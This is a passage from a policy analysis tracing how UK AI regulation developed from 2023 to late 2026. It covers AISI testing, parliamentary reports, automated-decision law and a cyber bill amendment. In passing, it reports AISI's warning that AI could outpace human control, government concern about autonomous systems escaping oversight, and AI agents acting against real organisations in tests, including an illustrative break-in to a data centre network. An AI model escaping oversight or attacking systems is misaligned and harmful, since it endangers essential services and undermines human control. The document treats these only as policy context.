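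MPs nevertheless reached conclusions close to Ada's. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including no statutory power to obtain models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The committee, whose members come from three parties, praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

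### What became of recommendations 15 and 16

The table compares examples Ada gave of the monitoring and reporting it wanted with what existed in late 2026. The right-hand column draws on AISI's published work, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's findings and the Cabinet Office's announcement.

| Ada's proposal in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **15:** A public national record of AI harms and failures | AISI has published no such record. Ministers were considering how organisations might report serious incidents and near misses. |
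| **15:** Tests of foundation models for harmful behaviour and dangerous information | AISI does this extensively for cyber, chemical and biological risks, but has published no evaluation of environmental impact. |
| **15:** Tests of models adapted for particular sectors, such as medical diagnosis | AISI has published studies of some uses, including office work, but none of medical diagnosis. |
| **15:** Regular monitoring of computing power used for AI | AISI has published no regular data. |
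| **16:** Notice of large training runs | No AI law requires it. A company may tell AISI if it chooses. |
| **16:** Access to training data | No AI law requires it. |
| **16:** Results of in-house audits | No AI law requires them. AISI sees some companies' internal safeguards by agreement. |
| **16:** Supply chain data | No AI law requires it. |
| **16:** Coverage of all powerful models available in the UK | AISI chooses which models to test. It can download some without the developer's help, including several Chinese ones. |

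The government made most progress where it needed only money and skilled staff. Ada had suggested testing as a small pilot project, and AISI turned it into a large research programme. The government made much less progress on measures that required companies to hand over information. The omission of incident reporting is striking because the idea had support within the industry. Ada cited a small survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% of whom agreed that companies should report safety incidents and near misses to the authorities.

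On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to a committee of senior MPs from a letter in which AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times reported that AISI also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

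Burnham proposed that developers everywhere disclose what they know about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. He hoped to include these principles in an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Budget had provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In the meantime, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. Ada had proposed similar voluntary terms in July 2023 as a first stage until Parliament could pass a law.

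## The law from February 2024 to December 2026: promises, delays and partial measures

In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's government responded to the consultation on its white paper and left the five principles without legal force. It reported that many respondents saw benefits in a statutory duty on regulators, though some accepted that starting without one allowed useful flexibility. Ministers wanted that flexibility while they were still building the scheme, and promised to keep the need for a duty under review. Before deciding, they would read regulators' plans for AI, review regulators' powers and consider what new laws should apply to developers. Only the regulators' plans had a deadline, 30 April 2024.

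### Money and plans for the regulators

The government gave regulators £10 million to develop research and practical tools for dealing with AI. Ada had wanted funding on the scale of aviation or medicines regulation, which costs tens of millions of pounds a year. An equal split among the 14 bodies that ministers asked for plans would give each about £700,000. In the same announcement, the government gave £80 million to nine AI research hubs. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the regulators' £10 million clearly insufficient.

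Ministers asked each body to describe its work on the principles, the AI risks in its sector, any skills shortage, and its plans for the next 12 months. The list of bodies included the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the exams regulator Ofqual, although Ada had thought oversight of education uneven. It left out the inspectorate for employment agencies, even though the white paper's example of a fictional recruitment company had relied on it.

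The regulators published their plans that spring. The ICO said the principles closely resembled the data protection law it already enforced, and the Financial Conduct Authority explained how its existing rules covered them. The EHRC prioritised police facial recognition and the use of AI in recruitment, but warned that its resources were limited. The plans support the government's view that a regulator with suitable laws could apply the principles without a new duty. They could do little for people in the areas Ada worried about most, because those areas had no regulator to write a plan.

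The central functions were supposed to find those areas. By February 2024 the government had recruited a team to monitor risks across the economy. It also promised a targeted consultation on its risk register, a steering committee with regulators, and a review of gaps in regulators' powers and remits. The review was close to what Ada had asked for in recommendations 5 and 7. Four regulators would also run a pilot advice service for businesses, but the plans included no equivalent of the ombudsman Ada had proposed for the public.

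### The case for binding rules on developers

On foundation models, the government moved further towards Ada's position. It made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations building "highly capable general-purpose AI", so that they would be accountable for making it sufficiently safe. Regulators would continue to deal with how other companies used the models. Ada had recommended this combination, but the government did not offer a draft law or a date for one.

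The proposal also covered fewer models than Ada wanted. The government defined highly capable general-purpose AI as foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It had a separate category for models with similarly advanced abilities in a single field, such as biology, and did not aim its proposals at their developers. Because the threshold was tied to the most advanced models, it would rise as the technology improved, and a model could fall below it without becoming any less dangerous. This was one reason Ada had wanted compulsory reporting for all powerful foundation models.

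### An election and a missing bill

Sunak called an election for 4 July 2024, and the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill lapsed because Parliament had not passed it. This preserved, for the time being, the restriction on automated decisions that Ada had defended in recommendation 1.

Labour won the election and set out its plans for new laws in the King's Speech in July 2024. It said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but its list of legislation did not include an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence. By June 2025 he had put the bill off in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. This made a narrow proposal depend on a separate, bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.

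Parliament did pass laws on particular uses of AI. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. It gives ministers the power to make AI-related amendments to the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to deal with illegal and harmful content. The effect depends on how ministers use that power.

The 2026 King's Speech included a Police Reform Bill with a legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. According to Osborne Clarke, the framework would specify when their use was justified, and a single independent body would oversee it. In 2023 the government had told Ada that the existing framework for biometrics was already comprehensive. In the new plan, the government accepts much of Ada's criticism as it applies to the police, but other law would govern use by employers and shops.

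Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was still struggling in October to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. The choice of risks matters as much as the reach of the rules, because a law to prevent a model from attacking a hospital's computers would need different powers from a law to help someone contest an unfair decision.

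### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

Labour revived parts of the lapsed data bill in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the general ban on important decisions made by machines alone. Previously, an organisation could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. It can now generally do so if it has a lawful basis for using the data, gives the person information about the decision, and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

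Stricter conditions, similar to the old ones, still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records or trade union membership.

In AWO's shift-management case, suppose the software cuts a worker's hours from 30 a week to 18. The worker's position depends on several questions:

- Did a manager have any meaningful involvement? If so, the rule on automated decisions does not apply. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.
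- Was the effect significant? Losing 40% of one's hours probably would be, but a less convenient shift might not.
- Did the software use sensitive data? If it relied on records of illness, for example, the employer would have to meet the stricter conditions.
- If it did not, has the employer provided the safeguards? The worker can ask for a human to intervene, but the Act does not entitle them to get the hours back.

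Before the Act, the employer would have had to justify automating the decision at all. It could have argued that the worker's contract made automation necessary, but consent would have been hard to rely on, because workers may fear the consequences of refusing. Now it can usually rely on its own legitimate interests, provided it puts the safeguards in place. Ada had warned about this shift from preventing automated decisions to letting people challenge them. The duty to provide information could still help the worker find out why their hours had fallen.

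The lawyers had assumed that the earlier bill was in force. Its rule on automated decisions was very similar to the one Parliament eventually passed, so the lawyers' ratings for this case still offer some guidance on the present law.

Ada had more success with its other objections. Labour dropped the earlier bill's plans to weaken the requirements for record-keeping and risk assessment and to give ministers power over the ICO's codes of practice. This partly met Recommendation 1, in which Ada had asked the government to rethink the bill, but Labour kept the change that mattered most to people facing automated decisions.

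### "Patchy and confused"

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a conclusion close to Ada's. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law "patchy and confused". The committee had started its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Witnesses included technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. It heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people.

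| Issue | Ada in July 2023 | The committee in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Weak or missing oversight in employment, education, policing and much of central government | Many laws and regulators, but gaps that leave some people without redress |
| Coordination | Central functions inside government, and perhaps a backstop regulator | A new AI regulator |
| Liability | Clearer law, because large developers could push risk onto smaller firms | Responsibility for whoever can best prevent harm, because developers have "far too much freedom" to pass on liability |
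| Dangerous uses | New legal limits on biometrics if a review found them necessary | A ban on the most dangerous uses of AI |
| Legislation | A statutory duty on regulators and a law on foundation models | A dedicated AI bill with strong sanctions |

The committee found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. The central functions had been meant to do this, which was partly why Ada had accepted the sector-based design. The team monitoring risks across the economy had been in the science and technology department, which Andy Burnham's new government disbanded in July 2026, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. By July 2026, Ada also wanted a dedicated AI regulator.

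Ada asked whether regulators could apply the government's own principles, while the Joint Committee on Human Rights started from people's rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. This explains why the committee was readier to ban some uses outright. Its recommendations resemble the EU's AI Act, which Ada had deliberately not asked Britain to copy. The committee took its own evidence, so its findings on gaps and liability give Ada's criticism some independent support. However, its examples, like AWO's cases, do not show how common such harm is.

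The committee thought the government had taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. In October ministers returned to those risks, using a bill already well advanced in Parliament.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced this bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It updates 2018 rules that require energy and water companies, hospitals and some digital services to protect themselves from cyberattacks. The bill extends these rules to large data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances. It also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", whose failure could seriously affect the economy or society.

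Ian Murray, the minister who opened the Commons debate in January 2026, used a cyberattack to explain why the bill would cover suppliers (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals, and delayed 11,000 appointments. The hospitals depended on a company that the 2018 rules did not properly cover. Hospitals and power companies may come to depend similarly on an AI developer, but Murray did not list AI developers among the organisations the bill would add to the rules.

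Murray also left government departments out of the bill, promising to hold them to equivalent standards through an action plan backed by more than £210 million. Sir Oliver Dowden, a Conservative former deputy prime minister, warned that ministers talk about cybersecurity until other priorities take over, and said that legal requirements force them to pay attention. Ada had made a similar argument for putting a statutory duty on regulators. Because of this exclusion, the bill would not directly regulate the department running the benefits chatbot in AWO's third case.

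Companies covered by the bill would have to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Some would also have to warn affected customers. The reporting duty would extend to significant breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. If an AI agent broke into a data centre's network without disrupting service, the operator might have to report it. But the operator would know only what had happened on its own systems, and the records that could explain why the agent acted that way might belong to the agent's developer.

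MPs passed the bill on 16 June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords. There Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a clause on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute, according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. The clause would have given the institute legal powers it lacked.

On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would "explore" strengthening the bill against AI risks to essential services, including loss of control, in which an autonomous system escapes human oversight. The same day, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in 2023.

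### What the October amendment would do

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. The amendment aimed to find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, which is made by ministers under an Act and which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not change.

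Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a much broader measure. On Smith's reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order developers to test their models, and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, even if anyone could download that model.

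Ministers emphasised the purpose of the power and Smith emphasised what it would allow, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. To learn why an AI agent attacked a water company, an investigator might need the developer's records and a chance to test the model. A narrow purpose can therefore require strong powers over a developer that had no direct dealings with the water company. Because the power would be tied to essential services, the government would have no obvious reason to investigate a model that sifted job applications unfairly. Secondary legislation will determine much of the remaining detail, including how readily ministers can use the powers before anything has gone wrong.

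Smith also complained that the government had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving perhaps one day for proper scrutiny. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but they had finished their detailed work on the bill in June, four months before the clause existed. As of 5 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Business Quarter reported that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

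If the clause becomes law, it will partly meet recommendation 7, in which Ada asked for powers over developers as well as the businesses using their products. It could also supply some of the information Ada asked for in recommendation 16, but after an incident, whereas Ada wanted it early enough to prevent one.

### The case against a wider law

Narayan has not ruled out further legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office announcement, but the government would not "look to law alone". The cyber amendment is a fair example of what this approach can achieve. AI agents acted against real people and organisations during AISI's tests in July, and by October ministers had proposed a power aimed at broadly similar incidents. A broad AI law written in 2023 might not have covered them.

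But ministers could act quickly because a suitable bill was already in Parliament. The approach also works best for sudden, highly visible failures. A worker who loses hours to a badly designed scheduling system is unlikely to prompt a similar response.

Another objection is that Britain could lose access to the best models if it adopts tougher rules. The country has no leading general-purpose AI developer, as Smith pointed out, and needs American models to find weaknesses in its software before attackers do. Two government pilots using advanced AI support this point, having helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) similarly described AISI as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress while following "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

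According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blamed "regulatory friction".

The figures give limited support to that explanation. Britain had no law specifically regulating AI developers, so such a law cannot have caused its 7% rate. Data protection or online safety law may have contributed, but a company might also launch late because it is short of computing power or puts its largest market first. The EU's rate was four percentage points higher. Even if European regulation caused the whole difference, the EU's AI Act covers far more than the British amendment, so the gap is a poor guide to the amendment's likely effect.

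The percentages also combine delayed releases with withheld ones. Losing a model that hospitals used to find security flaws could do far more harm than waiting a week for a new image generator. To weigh such harms against the benefits of a law, ministers would need to know which models arrived late, how long they took and why.
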